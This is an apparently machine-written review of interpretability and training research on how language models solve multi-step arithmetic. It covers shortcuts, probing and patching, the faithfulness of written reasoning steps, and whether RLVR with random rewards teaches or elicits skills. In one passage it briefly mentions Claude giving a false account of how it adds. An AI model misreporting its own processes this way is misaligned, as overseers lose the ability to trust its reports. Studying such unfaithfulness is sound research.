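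The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes six tokens. When a token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the last token of each step could not attend directly to the previous step, and the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step.

However, the model's success doesn't show that it learned a general procedure. In the training data, the variable in each step always refers to the result just before it, so a model can ignore the variables' names, keep a running total and apply each new operation to it. This method works for a problem of any length, so the six-step and seven-step tests can't detect it. It fails on "c = 1 + d, a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5", where the model has to use the names to work out which calculation comes first. A model that keeps a running total computes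 intermediate values, but it also relies on a shortcut because it uses a variable's position instead of its name.

### Chaining the numbers when the order varies

Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same problems with the steps shuffled. It solved all the two-step problems but only about 40% of the five-step ones. Its accuracy depended mainly on how many steps subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a, rather than a number, as in b = a − 3. The order of the steps in the test problems made little difference.

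| Five-step problems: steps that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, steps in order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Accuracy, steps shuffled | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The model did no better than chance once two steps subtracted a variable. With 23 possible answers, guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that the model chains the numbers together without computing the variables. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, it can calculate 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second step is b = 3 − a instead, the signs of the 6 and the 2 have to flip, which gives 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 when totals wrap round at 23. In general,

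answer = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ (−1)^*k*ᵢ *n*ᵢ

where *n*ᵢ is a number in the problem, *s*ᵢ is the sign it has in its own step and *k*ᵢ is how many later steps subtract a variable. If no step does, every *k*ᵢ is 0 and the model can add up the signed numbers in any order. Otherwise it has to know which steps come later, and shuffled text doesn't show this directly.

The formula also means that a model could solve all these problems by tracking signs, without computing any intermediate values. High accuracy on subtracted variables would therefore not prove that a model works step by step, so the patching evidence for the fixed-order model matters.

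Lin and colleagues also patched a larger, pretrained GPT-2 that they had trained on shuffled problems. For steps such as a + 3, 3 + a and a − 3, only the activations at the numbers and the final position affected the answer. For 3 − a, the activation at the variable also affected it. This fits the idea that the model chains numbers where it can.

But part of the failure may come from a lack of examples. A quarter of the steps subtract a variable, so all four later steps do so in only 1 in 256 (0.25⁴) five-step problems, or about 98 of the 25,000 five-step templates in the original training set. On these problems, with the steps in order, the pretrained model scored 5%. It scored 25% when the researchers doubled the number of templates, and 47% when they used 500,000 five-step templates. With three subtracted variables, it reached 92%, which chaining alone can't explain.

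Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, but these gains suggest that more data fixes much of it. Rarity can't explain the first model's failures, because about 21% of its five-step training problems subtracted exactly two variables and it still got such problems wrong.

### Large models that answer at once

The researchers also gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024 and told them to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. When the problems were about numbers of apples and the steps were in order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% with no subtracted variables to 79% with one and 35% with two.

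This pattern is consistent with chaining, but the researchers didn't examine these models' activations. A model that computes every intermediate value could also fail more often if 6 − c is harder for it to compute than c − 6.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, provide some evidence from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. They ran the model on expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), then inserted its activations into a run on an expression of zeros, such as 0 + (0 − 0), to see which number it would produce. At the last token, the intermediate and final results both began to appear around layer 31. For one group of expressions, the intermediate result then faded as the final result became easier to recover.

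In those cases the model probably computes the 4 first and turns it into 7 a few layers later, at the same token position. The timing alone doesn't show that the 7 depends on the 4. Other types of expression followed different patterns, so a large model may compute an intermediate value for some problems and not for others.

### Values that appear as the model writes

When a model writes out its steps before answering, the answer may depend on the written numbers. Claude's false account of how it adds was different because it came after the calculation. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written steps influence the answer in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion weights. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" Worked examples led the models to copy the equations and write B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then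 A = 6. Most models solved nearly all of these problems.

The researchers trained linear probes to read A and B at every layer and token position, and tested the probes on sums they hadn't been trained on. The table shows the probes' best accuracy before and after the models started writing.

| Model | B, before | B, after | A, before | A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5% | 100% | 17.9% | 100% |
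| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.4% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 100% | 26.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28.9% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |

Accuracy of 17.8% recurs in several models, probably because a probe gets that score by always choosing the most common digit. So before writing, these models had little or no linearly readable information about the final answer. They had some information about B, especially the largest Qwen model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe for B first passed 90% accuracy just before the model wrote B's value.

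Kudo and colleagues added an equation that the problem didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5. Before Qwen2.5 7B began writing, probes identified the value of C almost as accurately as that of B, which the problem did need (43.7% against 47.7%). After that, accuracy rose to 100% for B but never exceeded 23.7% for C. The model had apparently partly worked out each equation as it read the problem, whether or not the answer depended on it.

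To find out which values the model used, the researchers patched Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 problems. They left the text unchanged but replaced the hidden states for one equation with those from a different problem, four layers at a time. For example, while the model worked on A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, they inserted states from A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4. If the inserted states determine B, the model should write B = 6 instead of B = 4.

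Replacing the states for B's equation in the question had almost no effect on the value the model wrote for B, but replacing the states for the copy of that equation in the model's solution changed the value. When the model later filled in the 4 in A = 2 + 4, only the states at the written result, B = 4, had a strong effect, so the model seems to read that result instead of calculating B again. In most of the other model families, the equation in the question weakly influenced the value of B.

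The measure is less informative for the final answer. Kudo and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if the model gave the other problem's answer, which is 7 here. If a swap changed B to 6 but left A = 2 + B intact, the model would answer 8 and the swap wouldn't count. They also recorded how often the model kept its original answer, which helps detect such partial effects.

Qwen2.5 7B was right 77.8% of the time when it wrote only the final answer, compared with 99.5% when it wrote B = 5 first. The model can therefore do many of these calculations in its hidden states and still depend on the written values when they are present.

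Ordinary word problems provide weaker evidence for the same view. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict whether its written solutions to GSM8K problems would be correct. Predictions from the first steps scored about 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while those from the last steps reached 0.87. This is consistent with the outcome being undecided when the model starts writing. But the classifiers predicted success or failure, not the intermediate values, so they may have detected something else, such as the difficulty of the problem.

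### When the written step stops mattering

Whether a model uses a written step can depend on how reliable such steps were in its training data. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers on two million chains in which totals wrap round at 97:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

They replaced a number at random in some of the problems and some of the written steps, but kept the original final answers. To test the trained models, they replaced the intermediate value (here 18) with a random number and recorded how often the model's preferred answer stayed the same. This rate should be near 0 if the model calculates from the written step, and near 1 if it calculates directly from the problem.

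With no corrupted data, the share was 0. Both methods would have fitted the training data perfectly, so training seems to favour the easier one, which is to use the written step. That leaves one operation to do instead of two. When the problem had three operations, the models kept using the written step at higher levels of corruption.

When 1% of the problems and 10% of the written steps were wrong, the model first learned to use the written step and got about 90% of the answers right. With more training, it switched to the problem itself and reached about 99%. In each phase, its accuracy matched the reliability of the information it used. When the researchers reversed the two error rates, it kept using the written step. When both rates were 10%, it learned to compare the two, and when they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all answers.

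Wang and colleagues also tested whether an easy cue makes models skip the written step. They used chains of the form

(*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → answer

with totals that wrap round at 38, and examined problems in which the multiplier *c* was 0, 2 or 19. A multiplier of 0 gives the answer 0 whatever *d* is. According to the paper, replacing *d* changed the answer less often for these multipliers, which it takes as a sign that the model skipped the step. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite direction, but its figure caption and appendix imply this one.)

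This comparison is weak evidence of skipping, because a model that always uses the written step would show the same difference. If such a model receives a random new value of *d*, the product stays the same every time when *c* = 0, half the time when *c* = 19 and 5% of the time when *c* = 2. The average for these three multipliers is 52%, compared with 8% across all 38. The paper's supporting measures have the same weakness, since a wrong *d* still leads to the right answer when *c* = 0. Testing the multiplier 2 alone would be more informative, because a rate of unchanged products well above 5% would suggest that the model had bypassed the step.

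Multiplying by 0 gives 0 for every *d*, so skipping that multiplication also isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far. It would be one if the model also answered 0 when the multiplier is 2.

### Text, hidden states or extra computation

Written steps add meaningful text, but they also change the hidden states that later tokens draw on and give the model more passes through its layers before it has to answer. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) treats these effects as rival explanations of why written reasoning helps, and argues that researchers should look first to the path of hidden states. On this view, the text is only a partial report of that path, and extra computation helps by letting the path develop further.

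The accounts make different predictions for a problem like the one Kudo and colleagues used, in which a model writes B = 5 and then A = 1 + 5 = 6.

| Change | If the text carries the value | If separate hidden states carry it | If only extra computation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the written "B = 5" to "B = 7" | The answer becomes 8 | The answer stays 6 | The answer stays 6 |
| Keep the text but swap in hidden states for B = 7 | The answer stays 6 | The answer becomes 8 | No specific new answer |
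| Replace the written step with filler, such as dots | Accuracy falls to the level without steps | Some of the benefit may remain | Most of the benefit remains |

Each change to the text or hidden states needs a control. Wang proposes comparing edited text with other text of the same length, and a swap of hidden states with an irrelevant swap. Another condition should add only computation. Without these controls, a researcher can't tell whether a change worked because of its content or because it disturbed the model or gave it more computation.

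Wang also tested three open models. On a corrected version of GSM8K, disabling selected hidden states lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points more than an irrelevant change did. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher with those states intact and the text corrupted than with the text intact and the states disabled. On competition-style problems, however, methods that used more computation to search and check beat the best alternative by 3.4 points. Wang therefore presents hidden states as the default explanation, except where a task makes the text essential or depends mainly on search.

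### How the argument fares against the experiments

The text can carry a value that the model uses. Editing the written number changed the answer in the small transformers trained on clean chains, but mostly didn't in those trained with many faulty steps. Both kinds of chain had the same length, so extra computation can't explain the difference. In *The Readout Shortcut*, appending "Therefore, the answer is 45" also changed a language model's answer, although the model only had to copy the number.

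Lin and colleagues' fixed-order model computed its intermediate values without writing any of them, so a model doesn't always need text to compute them. This supports Wang's claim that hidden states can carry a calculation on their own, but it doesn't show that they do so when a model writes its steps.

Kudo and colleagues' swaps address that case, though they don't fully separate text from hidden states. Later tokens receive the information that the model wrote 5 through the hidden state at that 5, so replacing the state is much like editing the text. The swaps at the question's equation are more useful. If a separate hidden path carried B from the question to the later steps, those swaps should have changed B, and in Qwen2.5 7B they almost never did. The probes also detected little sign of the final answer before the model began writing, whereas Wang expects hidden states to settle on an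 answer early in many cases.

Wang could reply that this case is an exception because Kudo and colleagues' worked examples made the text essential. But nothing checked the written steps, and the model could solve most of the problems without them. If examples of written steps are enough to create an exception, the default may not apply to much written mathematics. Wang criticises the extra-computation account because it can explain almost any result afterwards. The same objection applies to his exceptions unless researchers classify each task before testing it, as he did for his own experiments.

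Lin, Kudo and the synthetic study's researchers did not test filler tokens. Wang cites a 2024 study by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which meaningless tokens preserved much of the benefit of written steps on some tasks. So it is unclear how much of Qwen2.5 7B's rise from 77.8% to 99.5% came from the written 5 and how much from the extra tokens. Replacing "B = 5" with the same number of dots would help separate the two effects. If accuracy stayed near 99.5%, the model wouldn't need the written value. A fall to about 77.8% would suggest that it does, provided the model had enough exposure to dots that their unfamiliarity didn't cause the errors.

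## Did training teach the skill or bring out one already there?

Qwen2.5 7B can calculate in its hidden states, and it can also use the numbers it writes down. These findings don't show which part of its training produced either ability. A stage of training may teach a method the model lacked, elicit one it already had, or make it more likely to recall an answer from its training data.

### What the pretraining documents contribute

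To find the training documents behind an answer, *influence analysis* estimates how much the model's loss on that answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more during training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied it to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using a sample of five million pretraining documents. The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions, but rarely for simple math problems such as finding the slope of a line. For the math problems, many showed the method instead, as a formula or as code, and documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others.

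This suggests that the models learned methods in pretraining and applied them to new numbers. But the estimates rely on approximations, and the sample covered only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed documents containing the exact answers.

### How rewards change the model

Most research on whether RLVR teaches or elicits uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and each response *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, usually 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each response with its group by calculating an *advantage*:

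*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model writes four responses to the problem about Tom's 47 and 28 marbles, and only the first gives 75. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes every token in the first response more probable and every token in the others less probable, regardless of how much each token contributed to the solution. If all four responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

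GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can push the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The token then contributes

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

to the quantity that training tries to increase. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Training therefore gains nothing by raising a token with a positive advantage above 1.2 times its old probability, or by lowering one with a negative advantage below 0.8 times.

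If a coin flip decides each reward, right and wrong responses have the same chance of a positive advantage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey research on unreliable rewards and describe how much signal remains. If the check accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, random errors multiply the learning signal by

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

In one cited experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a test after researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of the training questions (*J* = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When they inverted the rewards for 50% of the questions (*J* = 0), the model didn't learn. Assigning rewards by coin flip also gives *J* = 0, so it shouldn't make a model better at mathematics.

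### Large gains from worthless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
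| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding responses by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of responses at random had a similar effect, though at different speeds. But the spurious rewards nearly always failed to improve models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

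Qwen2.5-Math-7B also wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*, and the other model families used it less effectively. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with spurious rewards, the model wrote code in about 90% or more of its solutions.

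Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%, which gives its starting score of 49.4% (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0). If it had always written code, with the same accuracy as before, it would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Writing more code can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4-point improvement after training, unless the solutions also became more accurate. It might explain less, because the model may have chosen code for easier problems.

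The researchers therefore encouraged code reasoning directly, by prompting for it and by rewarding it. Both methods raised accuracy significantly. This is good evidence that code reasoning helps this model and that training can elicit it.

### Was the starting score too low?

A model can appear to improve because the researchers tested it badly at the start. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what the original model achieves without training through ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

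Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. The gain is only two points smaller than the gain from training with random rewards, and it required no change to the model's weights.

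Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that removing the official chat template substantially raised the model's score before RLVR. The likely reason is that the template puts each problem in a conversation format that the model's pretraining hadn't included. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR brought the model back to the score it had already reached without the template.

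Most of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from making up for an unsuitable prompt. This still counts as elicitation, since the model already had the ability and the test failed to bring it out. The objection is weaker for training with correct rewards, which raised the score almost ten points more than the unrelated prompt did.

### Can clipping favor what the model already does?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from coin-flip rewards to clipping. They proposed this explanation in 2025 but left the exact mechanism to future work. Their revised version of February 2026 gives the explanation a more central place.

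If a token's probability was 0.5 when the model wrote the response, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Later updates from the same batch can move the probability past either limit. Above 0.6, a positive advantage no longer has any effect, but a negative one still pushes the probability down. Coin flips make the two equally likely, so the average push is downward. Below 0.4 the opposite happens, and the average push is upward. Clipping therefore pulls the probability back towards its old value whenever it passes a limit.

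For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the downward pull above 1.02 never occurs, but the upward pull below 0.68 still does. On average, random rewards then make tokens that were already very likely even more likely. If those tokens belong to a good method, accuracy can rise even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

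Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that this bias is too small to explain the gains. They proved that the average correction the upper limit makes to the training objective stays within a bound that shrinks as the update steps get smaller. They agree that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. In their experiments, accuracy sometimes rose as outputs became more predictable and sometimes as they became less predictable.

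Mao and colleagues tested this more directly by updating the model only once for each group of responses. The current and old probabilities should be almost identical at that update, so their ratio ρ is close to 1 and clipping has no effect. In one set of 55 runs, no ratio passed a clipping limit at any of the 27,500 steps, yet some models trained on random rewards still improved. In their later experiments, at least one token passed a limit at only 0.24% of steps.

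These runs show that random rewards can help without clipping, at least in OLMo-2. Clipping may still contribute in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the training setup was different. But even there, a bias towards probable tokens doesn't explain why those tokens lead to right answers.

### Remembered test problems

Wu and colleagues think the probable tokens belong to remembered solutions. To look for contamination, they used a *partial-prompt test*, in which they gave models only the first part of each test problem and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B invented a different question.

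The table shows how often each model reproduced the exact ending after seeing 60% of a problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The 54.6% figure is hard to explain without contamination, especially since it drops to zero on the two most recent tests. Without the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. That is higher than the 49.4% it started at on the complete problems in the original random-reward study.

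But a model that remembers a problem may not remember its answer. It may reproduce the missing text and then solve the problem, and its continuations did contain coherent reasoning. The test also used truncated problems, so it doesn't show what the model relies on when it sees the whole text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and proposes an internal circuit that retrieves remembered answers.

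The original study's results are also consistent with contamination. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, the rewards that didn't use the correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. However, each test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10.2 points is about three problems.

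Wu and colleagues then built a test that the model couldn't have seen. *RandomCalculation* generates arithmetic expressions from fractions, squares, cubes and whole numbers up to 100. One five-step example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.0004

The model would rarely get every decimal right, so the correct reward gives partial credit. If the model answers *m* and the true value is *t*, the reward is

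1 − 0.5 × min(|*m* − *t*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*m* − *t*| / |*t*|, 1)

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the example above, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and an answer that is off by 10 earns just under 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on both five-step and ten-step problems. With random rewards, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, its performance collapsed.

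Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. Their results rule out the idea that random rewards improve this model's mathematics in general, but they don't show that contamination was the cause. Besides being new to the model, the RandomCalculation problems need no interpretation and consist of long calculations with awkward decimals. A model that can't run code gains little by writing code for them. Under the elicitation account, random rewards would therefore also fail on these problems, because the model has no better method to bring out. To separate the two accounts, researchers need new problems on which a method the model already knows would help.

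### Does a strong starting model explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families as well, including a model with 32 billion weights, and argue that contamination of Qwen-Math can't be the whole explanation. They explain the gains by the accuracy of the model's responses during training. When seven of eight responses are right, random rewards can go to at most one wrong response, compared with as many as seven when only one is right. A stronger model should therefore be harmed less by random rewards and be more likely to improve.

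Chen and colleagues' Llama results conflict with those of Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, who found little or no benefit in that family. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to details of the training algorithm and the evaluation. Whether a model family benefits seems to depend on the training and testing setup as well as the model.

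### Fresh word problems and unreliable gains

Mao and colleagues tested all these explanations by training snapshots of OLMo-2 from many points in its development. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. The model couldn't have memorised answers to the test problems in the way Wu and colleagues describe, although its training included similar ones.

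They repeated each experiment with different *seeds*, the starting values for the random choices made during training. The snapshots responded very differently to 500 steps of training:

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5.
- At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised it from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points. Random rewards added 4.3.
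- After another 5 billion tokens of *mid-training*, a stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text, random rewards raised it from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

Four of the eight runs behind the last average reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. The effect also didn't last across the 12 mid-training snapshots, where the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain and exceeded 10 points in only three.

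These gains are strong evidence that remembered answers aren't the general explanation. They don't rule out memory of a type of problem, because OLMo-2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems and other text in the same style. That stage may have taught the method that random rewards later brought out. But the amount and mixture of data and the learning-rate schedule also changed between snapshots, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered.

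Their comparison of two snapshots trained on identical responses and random rewards is relevant to Chen and colleagues' account because the same wrong responses were randomly rewarded in both. The best runs look very different from the averages.

| Responses written by | Snapshot trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
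| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

A single run produced most of the difference between the first two rows. The 80.0% run gained 66.5 points, while all 16 runs together gained about 16 × 4.5 = 72, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The last two rows are more convincing because the mid-training snapshot would still have gained almost 12 points on average without its best run.

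So the quality of the responses can't be the only factor. Mao and colleagues note that this doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' account of ordinary training, in which a stronger model also writes better responses. In the last two rows, the stronger snapshot wrote the responses, and both snapshots gained more from them on average.

### Why random training can help some runs

Mao and colleagues show mathematically why runs with random rewards diverge from one another. A group of coin-flip rewards is as likely as the same group with its ones and zeros swapped, and the swap reverses every advantage. The updates therefore average to zero before clipping and the optimizer modify them. But any single run still moves away from its starting point, and each update depends on where earlier updates left the model.

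A model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. Even if random rewards push the weights in no particular direction, a few lucky runs can therefore raise the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because the snapshot from the end of pretraining started with even lower accuracy and gained little from random rewards. Weights that solve the problems well must also be easy to reach from the starting weights.

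Mao and colleagues call this property *reachability*. For a starting model *M*, a set of permitted training procedures and a fixed training budget,

reachability of *M* = the highest average score that any permitted procedure achieves from *M*

where the average covers the random choices in training. The average score after random-reward training is therefore a lower bound on reachability, as long as the permitted procedures include it. Coin flips carry no information about correctness, so the rewards can't teach the model which answers are right.

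The best score can't safely replace the average, because a high best score shows that training can reach good weights, not that it usually does. To identify the best of 16 runs, the researcher also has to grade them with the correct answers, which brings back the information that the coin flips removed. The choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but even one bit can distinguish a successful run from a failed one.

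A model may learn something new from its own responses or from the prompts, so a gain doesn't prove that the complete method existed before training. The researchers also cut responses off after 96 tokens and, if they found no clearly marked answer, used the last number. A model could therefore have gained without learning a better method, by finishing sooner or marking its answer more clearly.

### Training on meaningless questions

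Mao and colleagues also trained the snapshot from 50 billion tokens into mid-training on questions made of random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer, while in the other they made the entire prompt random. In both conditions, they assigned rewards by coin flip and tested the model on real word problems with the normal instruction.

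The model started at 20.5%. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without it, every recorded score in 32 runs fell between 14.5% and 23%. Training changed the weights by a similar amount in the runs without the instruction, so a lack of training effect doesn't explain their low scores. The researchers report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The accuracy of the training responses can't explain this contrast, because neither condition included a problem to solve. The instruction apparently prompted the model to write something like a solution, and some runs strengthened a useful habit. But the instruction also appeared in the test, so only one group had practised responding to it. These runs may therefore have improved how the model follows that instruction, including how it presents an answer, rather than how it calculates. The 68.5% score is also weak evidence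 of the typical effect, because it is the best of 32.

Mao and colleagues describe a related experiment with real prompts, in which Clay and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were math problems. When the prompts came from WildChat, a broader collection, the model improved little on one math test and got worse on another. This also suggests that random rewards strengthen whatever the prompts lead the model to do.

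### Choosing between strategies

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer which methods the model had before RLVR. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this by teaching the model the methods before RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11 and replaced the numbers with unfamiliar symbols so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic.

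An *evaluation* problem gives a starting number and a list of operations to apply. An *inversion* problem gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number. For instance, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. The model can solve such problems in two ways:

- *Forward*: apply the operations to *x*, which gives *x* + 4 = 3, and solve for *x*. Modulo 11, *x* = 10.
- *Backward*: undo the last step, 3 − 1 = 2, and then the first, 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

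Forward reasoning is easier for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or an equal mixture, using problems with two to five steps. All three versions solved about 80% of new problems of that length, but for different reasons. The forward version solved nearly all the evaluation problems and 60–65% of the inversion problems, while the backward version solved 55–60% of the evaluation problems and nearly all the inversion problems. The mixed version chose a strategy at random.

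Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained each version using GRPO with correct rewards on problems with six to nine steps. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, while the mixed version reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem in all three runs. No new strategy appeared in any version, but the mixed version learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, which the researchers call *strategy selection*.

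The model also made fewer mistakes after choosing the right strategy. The researchers call this *strategy improvement* and found that it required harder problems than those used in fine-tuning. It contributed less to the gain than selection did.

An 80% score before RLVR therefore couldn't predict which version would benefit, because it didn't show which strategies the model had. The experiment also shows that a habit can spread without being generally better. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the solutions used forward reasoning, because the model was matching its strategy to the problem. Someone who saw only the rise in forward reasoning might wrongly conclude that training favored it.

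Qwen2.5-Math-7B's increased use of code may be a simpler version of the same process, but a model can't learn from random rewards which strategy suits which problem. Such rewards could help only if strengthening one common habit improved most answers. Repeating this experiment with random rewards would test whether strategy selection requires correct feedback. If it does, the mixed version should keep choosing at random or drift towards one strategy, and do no better than the forward or backward version.

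### Which results support teaching, elicitation or recall?

A single attempt can miss an ability that the model uses only occasionally, so researchers also let the original model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.05 on each attempt, it usually fails on the first but has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. Training that raises *p* to 0.9 makes a rare success reliable. Mao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which RLVR improved results when models had only a few attempts, but the original models could solve more of the problems when they had many attempts. That pattern favors the view that training brings out a skill already there. But many attempts allow lucky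 guesses, particularly when the answers are short numbers, so one success doesn't prove that the model has a sound method.

OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining is a borderline case. Correct rewards raised its accuracy from 2.5% to about 82%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points, so feedback about correctness clearly mattered. But GRPO can learn only from groups of responses whose rewards differ. If each of four responses has a 2.5% chance of being right, only about 10% of groups contain a right answer at the start. The model trained on 500 problems, so it made this improvement with few early successes to learn from. This suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of what it needed, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether RLVR added the missing part of a method or made an existing one reliable.

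| Model and task | Main result | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere models (7 and 35 billion weights), simple math problems | Influential documents often show the method but rarely the answer | Pretraining taught methods |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Random rewards and an unrelated prompt give similar gains, and the model reproduces many test problems | Elicitation, with recall responsible for an unknown share |
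| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RandomCalculation | Only correct rewards give steady gains | RLVR improved existing calculation skills |
| OLMo-2 7B at the end of pretraining, new word problems | Correct rewards add 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3 | Teaching or elicitation that needs correct feedback |
| OLMo-2 7B in early mid-training, new word problems | Random rewards add 26.8 points on average, with large differences between runs | Elicitation in some runs, not recall of answers |
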